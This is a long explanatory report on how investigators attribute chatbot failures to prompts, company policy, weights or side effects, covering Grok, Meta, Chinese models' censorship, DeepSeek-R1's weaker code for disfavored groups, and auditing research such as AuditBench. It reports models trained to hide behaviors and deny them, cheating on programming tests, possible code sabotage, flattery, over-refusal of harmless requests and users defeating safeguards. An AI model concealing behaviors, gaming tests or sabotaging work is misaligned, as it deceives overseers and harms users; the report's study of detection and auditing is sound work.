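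The unauthorized change may also explain less than xAI said it did. On May 15, Grok questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. xAI attributed this to the same change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. But the prompts xAI then published, which it had presumably approved, told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", as *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported. That instruction may have contributed, but it probably wasn't enough by itself, because The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) found Grok using mainstream academic sources on the Holocaust again by May 21.

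In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had just changed Grok's instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, so that change was an obvious possible cause. *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) covered complaints about the change on July 8, the day the antisemitic posts came to a head. xAI blamed different instructions. It said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to code "upstream" of the bot had brought back "a set of deprecated instructions", which stayed active for 16 hours.

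Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives xAI's account of how it found the cause. Engineers ran ablations on Grok's instructions and identified three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said these lines had made Grok put engagement above its values and echo hate speech already in a thread.

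That is a plausible mechanism, but outsiders could see only the posts and the shutdown that followed. The claims about the faulty update, the age of the instructions and the ablations come only from xAI. Willison searched the history of Grok's published prompts for the line about offending people and didn't find it. xAI may have retired the line before it began publishing prompts in May, or it may have used the line more recently without publishing it.

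xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk seemed to disagree. On July 12, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reported. Both statements could be partly right. A bug may have revived the old lines, which were presumably policy when someone wrote them, and the model may have learned enough extremist material in training to respond as it did. In that case the cause was mixed, and a different model given the same lines might only have been rude.

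### What "unauthorized" means

If xAI's account of the May episode is true, someone wrote the white genocide instruction on purpose but had no authority to decide what Grok should say, so it was neither a bug nor a policy. "Sabotage" might be the closest word, though the motive could have been milder. The weakness that let one person change a public chatbot without review is a separate problem, and xAI promised additional checks to fix it.

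The February instruction is harder to classify. The employee was evidently able to change the prompt and, according to Babuschkin, thought the change would help. If editing the prompt was part of the job, this looks more like a bad policy decision by someone junior than an attack on the system. xAI could still say that the employee had no authority over a subject as sensitive as criticism of its owner.

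What "unauthorized" means also depends on who made the change. If a company's owner orders an edit that skips the usual review, the edit breaks the company's procedure but is still policy, because the owner can overrule the procedure. The company could therefore truthfully call a change unauthorized even if its owner ordered it. What the company does later is some evidence of whether it wanted the change. Leaving an instruction in place after discovering it would amount to adopting it. Removing it quickly is weaker evidence, since a company would also remove an instruction it had wanted if that instruction caused a scandal.

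Both the February and May changes moved Grok toward Musk's interests or stated views. That is some evidence of a purpose, but employees who hoped to please Musk would produce the same pattern without being told to. Users also look especially hard for instructions that favor him, so they may have missed instructions that don't.

### Meta's written permission

Journalists had reported before August 2025 that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. An outsider could reasonably have blamed model error, because a model can learn to flirt from its training text. Reuters then obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots.

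Meta's standards permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters report in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025), but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and a false story about a royal's health as long as it carried a disclaimer. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, approved the standards. This is much better evidence that the standards were authorized than anything xAI released about Grok's instructions.

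Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies already prohibited sexualized roleplay between adults and minors, but admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and it declined to share the updated document. Another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, later conceded the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025).

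If Stone was right, Meta had two sets of written rules that contradicted each other. The standards probably had more effect on the chatbots, because the people who built and trained the chatbots were supposed to follow those standards. A rule that several departments approved is still a policy, though "erroneous" may be a fair description if the people who wrote it regret it.

However, the document doesn't prove that Meta wanted its chatbots to flirt with children. Under its standards, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". The models may have learned to flirt from ordinary text, and trainers following the standards would have had no reason to correct this. The cause would then be both a learned behavior and a policy that allowed it.

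Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept the document confidential but found it frustrating, because such documents are among the best guides to what these systems will do. Behavior specifications are the public equivalent. The Future of Life Institute found detailed specifications only from Anthropic and OpenAI, though Meta has committed to publishing one.

### How complete the published prompts are

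After the May 2025 episode, xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said the public could review every change. This has sometimes made fixes easy to trace. When xAI corrected Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's views, Willison could link to the exact edit. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to requests through its API. That list does not include the personas whose prompts Grok's website had exposed.

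The record has since become less useful. The 2026 index, which used evidence up to June 3, dates the last update to December 2025. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts that users have extracted, describes Grok 4.2 as xAI's latest model, so xAI had a newer model in the meantime. xAI probably stopped publishing changes to its prompts, though it may have made none for months. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products, although the index still gave xAI credit.

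A published prompt may also differ from the live one because it is out of date. In July 2025, xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged it to publish every new prompt there automatically. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its website and mobile apps but not to its API, and they leave out the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use.

Even a complete and current prompt is only one component of a deployed system. Tests in April 2025 showed that Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning or an adjustment to the output probabilities. A routine model update or different search results could also have softened the answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more openness about these other controls.

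Regulators may see more than the public does. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to include a behavior specification and the system prompt in a report on each model. OpenAI and Google don't publish their chat prompts but have signed the code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

### Grok's image rules in 2026

In January 2026, users on X were getting Grok to undress women and children in photographs. One analysis put the rate at about 6,700 images an hour. Grok's safety rules, published on GitHub and then two months old, prohibited helping anyone who clearly intended to create sexual material involving children. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* reported that the same rules also instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily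 mean someone was underage.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, reads the line about "teenage" and "girl" as evidence of design. Salvaggio argues that it may have led the model to disregard warnings about child abuse material, and that mentioning the words at all could have made matters worse. The line shows that someone at xAI had thought about these requests and chosen to lean toward allowing them. But people often call adult women girls, so its author may only have wanted fewer mistaken refusals. We also can't tell from the line how much it affected the model's behavior. Salvaggio lists other places where a company can control images, including the training data, hidden rewriting of the user's request, and software that checks a picture before anyone sees it.

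The same prompts are now evidence in a lawsuit. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI (now called SpaceXSI, according to its *Terms of Service* (2026)) in the High Court in London over sexualized images and videos Grok made of her. Her lawyers cite an instruction that there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Read literally, that permits almost anything involving adults. GDN Online reports that the prompts also told Grok not to help users who were clearly trying to commit crimes, and that another line lifted restrictions on "fictional" adult content with dark or violent themes. Whether these lines permitted sexual images of a real woman without her consent depends on how they are read together and how the model applied them.

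Asato's claim also describes a video with sexual details that no user had requested. A permissive prompt could explain why Grok didn't refuse, but not why it added those details. They may have come from the model's training or from software that rewrote the request. The claim also alleges that xAI weakened its safety filters, and the prompt would not show that change.

xAI has taken a different position in a case of its own. In August 2026, it sued a user over child abuse material, alleging that he had engineered his requests to defeat Grok's safeguards, as The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reported. If that is true of him, the permissive lines may have mattered less in his case than in Asato's. Measuring their effect would take an ablation, using the original requests and the system as it was at the time.

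## Examining the model itself

An outside auditor can rarely remove the system prompt from a live product to see what it contributed. But if the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run the model without the developer's prompts and filters. Any behavior that remains must come from the weights or from the auditor's own setup. The auditor can also compare the model with earlier versions, and read or alter the numbers inside it as it runs.

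Chinese models are a good test case because several Chinese companies publish their models' weights and Chinese law requires AI services to restrict political content. An investigator therefore starts with some evidence of an intended policy and can ask how much of a model's behavior that policy explains.

### What an auditor can do with the weights

A chat app puts each message between markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An auditor who runs the model from its weights controls these markers as well as the words. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's answer, such as "One topic I avoid is", and the model continues. In *text completion*, the auditor leaves out the markers and gives the model ordinary text to continue, such as the opening of a report about the model's faults. In *user sampling*, the auditor ends the input at the marker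 that opens a user's turn, so the model writes a user's message. These methods can reveal things the model has learned not to mention when it answers as the assistant.

The auditor can also compare the finished model with its *base model*, the version trained to predict a huge body of text before the developer post-trained it to answer questions and follow rules. If both versions are public, the auditor can give them the same text to continue. A slant that the base model already has came from the pre-training text, while one that appears only in the finished model came from post-training, either because the developer meant to teach it or as a side effect.

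Other techniques use the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model calculates for each token.

| Technique | What the auditor does | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last | Which words were likely before the later layers changed the result |
| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a second network to break activations down into a few active features out of many thousands, then labels each feature by the text that activates it | Which topics are active inside the model |
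| Activation oracle | Gives the activations to a language model trained to describe them in words | A description to check by other means |
| Steering vector | Subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, then adds the difference while the model answers something else | Whether that difference changes the behavior |
| Concept erasure | Removes the part of the activations that encodes a concept | Whether the behavior depends on the concept |

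Altering a model's activations gives stronger evidence of a cause than reading them. A feature for Chinese politics might be active every time a model refuses a question, yet not contribute to the refusal. If erasing the concept stops the refusals, it probably did contribute. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses this approach to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. It describes two ways to remove the politics, which are rewording the prompt to mask its political intent and erasing political concepts from the activations. If the model then refuses less often, the politics had been triggering refusals, but this doesn't show whether the developer wanted that.

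### The app and the bare weights

Chinese chat services block some answers with software outside the model. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues intercepted the traffic between a browser and five services, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They sent each service 80 sensitive queries in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They found blocking when the question arrived, during web search, and as the answer came back. Most of the services blocked questions very consistently but answers much less so, and an almost complete answer sometimes reached the user's computer before the block.

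Users of DeepSeek's app could see a filter remove an answer the model had already written. Fortune (2025) described the app typing out paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs, then abruptly replacing them with a stock message suggesting another subject.

The weights themselves also contain restrictions. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied the version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, that people can run themselves. The researchers collected questions on sensitive topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that at least one of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe. This step matters because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of an existing set of prompts on Chinese topics, many of which were harmful in themselves. The researchers then kept the roughly 10,030 questions that R1 would not answer properly.

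R1 explicitly refused to answer only 2.7% of these questions and answered the other 97.3% with a standard statement favorable to China, such as that Taiwan has always belonged to China. A test that counted only explicit refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship. In both kinds of response, R1 left its usual reasoning section empty. The markers around that section come from DeepSeek's own training, not from web text, so R1 probably learned in post-training to leave it empty on these topics.

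These studies don't show how much censorship the app adds to what is already in the weights. Ablove and colleagues tested a different DeepSeek model, V3, with web search switched on. Naseh and colleagues chose their questions because R1 censored them, so the collection gives no overall rate. An investigator would need to send the same questions to the app and to the version of the weights it runs. The small "R1" models that fit on a laptop can't replace those weights, because they are other models that DeepSeek trained on R1's responses. Fortune found censorship far less consistent in them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot separate the effects of a closed model's weights from those of its filters.

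### Gaps in the data or a trained restriction

A model might avoid a subject because its training text hardly mentions it. This could happen without any decision by the developer, since decades of censorship have removed a lot of political material from the Chinese internet. But R1's training data evidently included much of what its answers leave out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers and found sensitive facts in the reasoning that the answers omitted or rewrote. Naseh and colleagues found a way to prompt the bare model that got past the censorship in 97.86% of their samples, which no prompt could have done if the facts had been missing from the training data.

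In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) tested the data explanation by comparing nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, each asked in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, BaiChuan 60%, and the American models between 0% and 2.8%. If Chinese-language text were the main cause, switching to English should have removed most of the gap. Refusals fell in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology or different customers are poor explanations.

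China's rules for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before that date, refused 10% of the time, while the later ones refused 32% to 60% of the time. This suggests that regulation may have increased refusals, but there is only one earlier model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins might also explain its low rate. They don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. Because they prompted the models through APIs, filters outside the weights may also have contributed.

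The difference between languages is hard to interpret in any case. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that both GPT-4o and Claude Opus leaned further toward Beijing's positions when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English. American companies made both models, so training text can probably produce some of the slant even without a Chinese developer. But a Chinese company that did most of its political training in Chinese would also produce a stronger slant in Chinese.

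Some of the behavior looks like a policy that spread further than needed. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which four Chinese models were asked 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 began with Australia and moved on to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. Whether a model switched to official Chinese positions depended much more on the topic than on the country. On sensitive topics, Kimi did so in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter.

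The approval rules may explain Kimi's account of Australia, which a regulator has no obvious reason to care about. According to CEIAS, a company must submit 2,000 test questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions, but the companies probably write those themselves. These rules give a company a strong reason to train its model to recognize sensitive topics and a weaker one to check whether that training also affects answers about other countries. The cause would then be mixed, since the model would have learned to extend an intended policy on domestic topics to foreign ones.

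The experiment can't confirm that the weights are responsible. It used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, and some hosts may add their own prompts. Each question was also asked only once in each language, and Claude scored the answers.

### Comparing activations with a second model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for restrictions like these inside the weights. Their method doesn't require the auditor to know what to look for. The auditor takes a suspect model and a public model believed to be clean, then fine-tunes the clean one to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The two should then match on ordinary subjects. On each new prompt x, the auditor measures the gap that remains:

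s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(rₗ, mₗ)]

Here rₗ and mₗ are the activations of the retrained model and the suspect at layer l, taken at the last token of the prompt, and the sum covers all the layers. The cosine is 1 when the two activations point in the same direction, so a layer that matches perfectly adds nothing. The gap is large when a prompt triggers a hidden behavior that the ordinary prompts never triggered. It is also large for prompts on nearby subjects, which gives the auditor a clue. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter, and its gap was unusually large for any prompt about Harry Potter.

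Each gap is measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Eight models with planted triggers scored from 7 to 205 on those triggers. On politically sensitive Chinese topics, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.0 and a small DeepSeek model scored 0.85, below the usual threshold of 1.645. The gap between the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 did not spike on Chinese politics, so post-training does not always cause a spike.

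Haselhorst and colleagues say that this can't establish whether Alibaba installed the behavior deliberately. The planted triggers' higher scores can't be used to test for intent either. Those triggers stand out because they were narrow and unusual, while a company can deliberately train a broad restriction that stands out much less. For political refusals, the regulations are better evidence of intent than anything yet found in the activations.

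### DeepSeek-R1's insecure code

No published rule explains another of R1's habits. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike tested the full-size weights without DeepSeek's app or API, so DeepSeek's external filters can't be responsible.

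CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". It sent each task five times with each of 121 combinations of these phrases, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A language model graded the security of the code. A person also graded a sample of 85 answers, and the model had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

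Two of the rates in the table come from CrowdStrike's report. The two for industrial control systems outside Tibet come from an earlier Washington Post article on the research, which Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes.

| Purpose named in the prompt | Answers with security flaws |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% |
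| Industrial control system run by Islamic State | 42.1% |

CrowdStrike compares the 27.2% with the 19% and calls the difference an increase of almost 50%. But part of that increase comes from asking for an industrial control system. If the two sets of figures use the same measure, adding Tibet raised the rate from 22.8% to 27.2%, an increase of about a fifth. With 250 answers for each combination, that would be 68 flawed programs instead of 57. If the answers were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four. A better test would compare the answers task by task.

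In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking results, since CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet. CrowdStrike does say that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code, presumably across many combinations. The effect is probably real, but the published figures don't show how large it is.

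R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. Nothing filtered the model's output, so the refusal must have come from the weights. These detailed plans differ from the empty reasoning that Naseh and colleagues found, so R1 may have learned more than one way of refusing.

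### Sabotage, side effect or association

The most alarming explanation for the insecure code is that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage the Chinese government's opponents. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the Washington policy institute FDD, leans toward this explanation. It argues that R1 added the flaws only after its reasoning had ended, which would be evidence against poor training data as the cause. But CrowdStrike describes that pattern for R1's refusals, not for the flawed code.

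CrowdStrike thinks R1 was probably not deliberately trained to write insecure code, and the rates give some support to this view. R1's code was worst for Islamic State, which almost every government opposes, and a saboteur interested in Tibet would gain little from raising the share of flawed programs by a few percentage points. However, a small increase would be harder to notice, so the rates don't rule out sabotage.

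Another possibility is that R1 picked up associations from its pre-training text. Programmers in Tibet may have published less code, or worse code, than programmers in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* notes that the most secure code in the tests was for American customers, which would fit this explanation. Hostile articles about a group might also lead the model to associate its name with bad things in general, including bad code. A Slashdot commenter suggested instead that any irrelevant detail distracts the model. CrowdStrike could test this by adding equally odd phrases about groups with no political significance.

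CrowdStrike prefers a third explanation, that the flaws are a side effect of political training. It points to *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow task changes its behavior on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant gave the user code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

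Two of their controls are relevant to DeepSeek. When the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had requested it for a computer security class, the hostility did not appear. The model that became hostile had apparently learned something about the assistant's attitude to the user as well as how to write bad code. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only if the prompt contained a certain phrase, it also gave hostile answers mainly when that phrase was present. A side effect of training can therefore depend on a trigger, just as R1's flaws seem to depend on the name of a group.

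On this account, DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the Communist Party's positions, and R1 learned to respond badly when certain groups came up, even in a coding task. The analogy is incomplete, because Betley and colleagues trained a model on bad code and it became hostile, while in CrowdStrike's explanation political training led to the bad code. CrowdStrike acknowledges that it lacks the information to determine the cause.

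Further tests could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could check for the bias in R1's base model, which DeepSeek has released. They could also take a different model that lacks the bias and train it only on approved answers to political questions.

| Explanation | R1's base model | Another model after political training only | DeepSeek's training records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Equally secure code for every group | Equally secure code for every group | Examples or rewards that favor flawed code for some groups |
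| Side effect of political training | Equally secure code for every group | Less secure code for the groups concerned | Political material, but nothing that links those groups to flawed code |
| Associations in the pre-training text | Already less secure code for those groups | Little change | Poor code or hostile text alongside the groups' names |

A base model continues text instead of following requests, so the researchers would have to give it half-written programs with comments that mention the customer. The explanations can also combine. For example, pre-training might create a hostile association that affects the code only after political training strengthens it. Outsiders could run the first two tests, but evidence of sabotage would probably have to come from DeepSeek's records.

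### How often auditors find a hidden behavior

These investigations began with a suspicion about politics. Auditing is harder when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured that difficulty in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors show up often, such as flattering the user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

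Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways, training some models on conversations in which the assistant showed the behavior and others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that the model had it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder method that rewarded evasive answers or a stricter one that also penalized confessions. The 14 behaviors, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession give 56 models.

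The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in most settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if another model judged any of the guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target model in each tool setting, for a total of 896 runs per setting.

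| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts generated in bulk | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts generated in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts generated in bulk | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Most of the gain came from having a second model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the choice was left to the agent, it never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. User sampling was especially good at exposing the favoritism toward Anthropic. The target model wrote messages in the voice of users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the target treated people from different companies.

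Sheshadri and colleagues class the three best tools as black-box because none of them uses activations. But most chat apps don't let users remove the markers around a message or write the start of the answer. Someone with the weights can always do both, so the weights can be valuable even to an auditor who never looks inside the model.

Tools that read or alter activations mostly helped on easier targets. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stricter training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. With sparse autoencoders, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but with bulk prefilling it found the bias in 15.

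The agent also had trouble using the tools' output. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Steering toward honesty made models claim faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence.

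A clean audit is therefore only moderately reassuring. Suppose an auditor thinks there is an even chance that a model has one hidden behavior, and uses a tool that finds it 58% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only from 50% to about 30%. The real false-alarm rate is unknown, because every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviors instilled by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than those that develop gradually during ordinary training.

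### Telling planted behavior from accidental behavior

Because Sheshadri and colleagues planted all 14 behaviors, AuditBench measures only whether an investigator can find a behavior. An agent that correctly reports flattery gets full marks even if it doesn't say whether anyone intended the flattery. Its report would be the same for GPT-4o, which began flattering users in April 2025 although no one at OpenAI had asked for that.

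A different experiment could test whether auditors can distinguish behavior that was trained on purpose from behavior that appeared as a side effect. Researchers would choose behaviors that can arise in both ways, such as flattery or cheating on programming tests. For each behavior, they would train one model toward it and a second model toward some other goal, keeping the second if the behavior appeared anyway. For flattery, the other goal might be higher ratings from users.

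The two models in a pair should show the behavior about equally strongly and on similar prompts. Both groups should also include the same mix of training methods. Otherwise an auditor could succeed by recognizing traces of one method, such as training on invented documents, which would not help with a company that used another method.

The auditors would then say which model in each pair had the planted behavior. With 40 pairs, an auditor who guessed at random would get 20 right on average, and 27 or more only about 2% of the time. Some auditors would have just the weights, while others would also have the base models, the training data or the researchers' messages. Comparing their scores would show how much each kind of access helps.

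The experiment should include one more case, in which the researchers discover an accidental behavior before release and decide to keep it. That decision makes the behavior an intended policy without changing the weights, so only auditors who have the researchers' messages could tell that it was intended.

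## Locating a fault in software, pipelines and groups of agents

Examining a model's weights cannot reveal a fault in the code, prompts or other models around it. Software engineers have long worked on the more general problem of finding which part of a system produced a failure, which they call *fault localization*. Three of their standard methods also work on AI systems, but require many more runs and give less certain results.

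### Ranking the parts that failing runs use

*Spectrum-based localization* compares the parts of a program that run when tests fail with the parts that run when tests pass. *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026) traces the idea to Tarantula, a tool that colored each line of code by how suspicious it was. Programmers have since tried many formulas for suspicion. A widely studied one, Ochiai, comes from molecular biology. *FDG* (2021) gives it as:

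Ochiai = e_f / √((e_f + n_f) × (e_f + e_p))

For each part of the program, e_f is the number of failing tests that run it, n_f is the number of failing tests that don't, and e_p is the number of passing tests that run it. A part scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does, and 0 if no failing test runs it.

As an invented example, suppose an online shop's checkout program has four parts, and four of its ten tests fail.

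| Part | e_f | n_f | e_p | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4/√(4 × 10) = 0.63 |
| Apply a discount | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4/√(4 × 5) = 0.89 |
| Convert the currency | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.50 |
| Add gift wrapping | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25 |

A programmer would look at the discount code first. But the score only measures correlation, so if the discount code always ran together with a faulty customer lookup, both would get the same score.

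This is a serious limitation for AI systems, because every request uses the weights and usually the system prompt. They would score 0.63 here, like the code that reads the order, whether or not they caused the failures. The method works better on parts that only some requests use, such as a filter, a retrieval source or a particular server. The graphics-chip configurations behind ChatGPT's nonsense in February 2024 would have scored high, provided the logs recorded which configuration handled each request.

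### Shrinking the failing case

*Delta debugging* removes every part of a failing case that isn't needed to reproduce the failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, applied it to the Mozilla web browser, which had crashed after 95 user actions. Their program reduced these to the three needed to cause the crash, and reduced 896 lines of a web page to the one line that caused the failure. The case study took 139 automated tests.

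*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes the algorithm. Suppose an assistant has an eight-line system prompt and refuses a harmless question only when lines 3 and 6 are both present.

1. The algorithm tests each half of the prompt by itself. Neither half causes the refusal.
2. It divides the prompt into quarters and tests each one. None causes the refusal, so it tries removing one quarter at a time. The refusal continues without lines 1 and 2, so it drops them.
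3. It keeps removing pairs of lines. Lines 7 and 8 turn out to be unnecessary, which leaves lines 3 to 6.
4. It moves on to single lines and drops 4 and 5. Removing either remaining line stops the refusal, so the search ends with lines 3 and 6.

This result is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. It may not include every cause. If line 3 and line 6 could each cause the refusal alone, the algorithm would stop after isolating line 3. A developer who deleted that line would still see the refusal and would have to search again. An ablation that removed one line at a time from the full prompt would find neither line, because the one that remained would still cause the refusal.

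The elements can be lines of a prompt, code changes or parts of a document. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) applies the method to the input of a trained model, shrinking the input while the model's prediction stays the same.

### Searching the history of changes

*Bisection* finds which change in a series introduced a fault. The programmer tests a version from the middle of the series. If it fails, the faulty change came at or before that point, and if it passes, the change came later. Each test halves the number of candidates, so a search through n changes takes about log₂(n) tests.

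*BISCEPTER* (2026) describes a bug in GCC, a widely used compiler, with 172,573 candidate changes. Bisection, which halves the list of candidates with each test, took 18 tests, in line with the base-2 logarithm of 172,573, which is 17.4. A variant that also used the history of earlier bugs took only 10. Faulty changes tend to be recent, and this one was only 181 changes back, so the variant saved tests by dividing the probability in half each time instead of the list.

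### Random results, small declines and combined causes

All three methods assume that a run clearly passes or fails and that repeating it gives the same result. Spectrum-based localization scores each part separately and bisection looks for a single faulty change, so both also work best when one part or change alone causes the failure. AI systems often don't meet these conditions.

If results are random, one passing run doesn't show that a version is sound. Suppose a faulty version misbehaves in one answer out of ten. A tester needs 29 good answers in a row to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

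Rare failures take far more runs to trace. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) describes an attack on crun, a program that runs software in isolated containers. It depended on timing and succeeded in only 13 of 2,000 attempts. A search through 67 changes would need at least about 1,584 runs on average to identify the right change 95% of the time. With the timing controlled so that the attack worked reliably, the search took 16 runs.

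Ordinary bisection can't recover from a misleading result, because it discards the half that contains the fault. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) describes a common remedy, which is to keep a weight for every candidate and adjust all the weights after each test. The number of tests then depends on how often a test gives the wrong answer. For an error rate r, an algorithm cited in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) needs roughly this many, apart from some smaller terms:

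log₂(n) / (1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r))

Finding which of 1,024 versions introduced a fault takes 10 steps with a perfect test and about 53 with a test that is wrong a quarter of the time.

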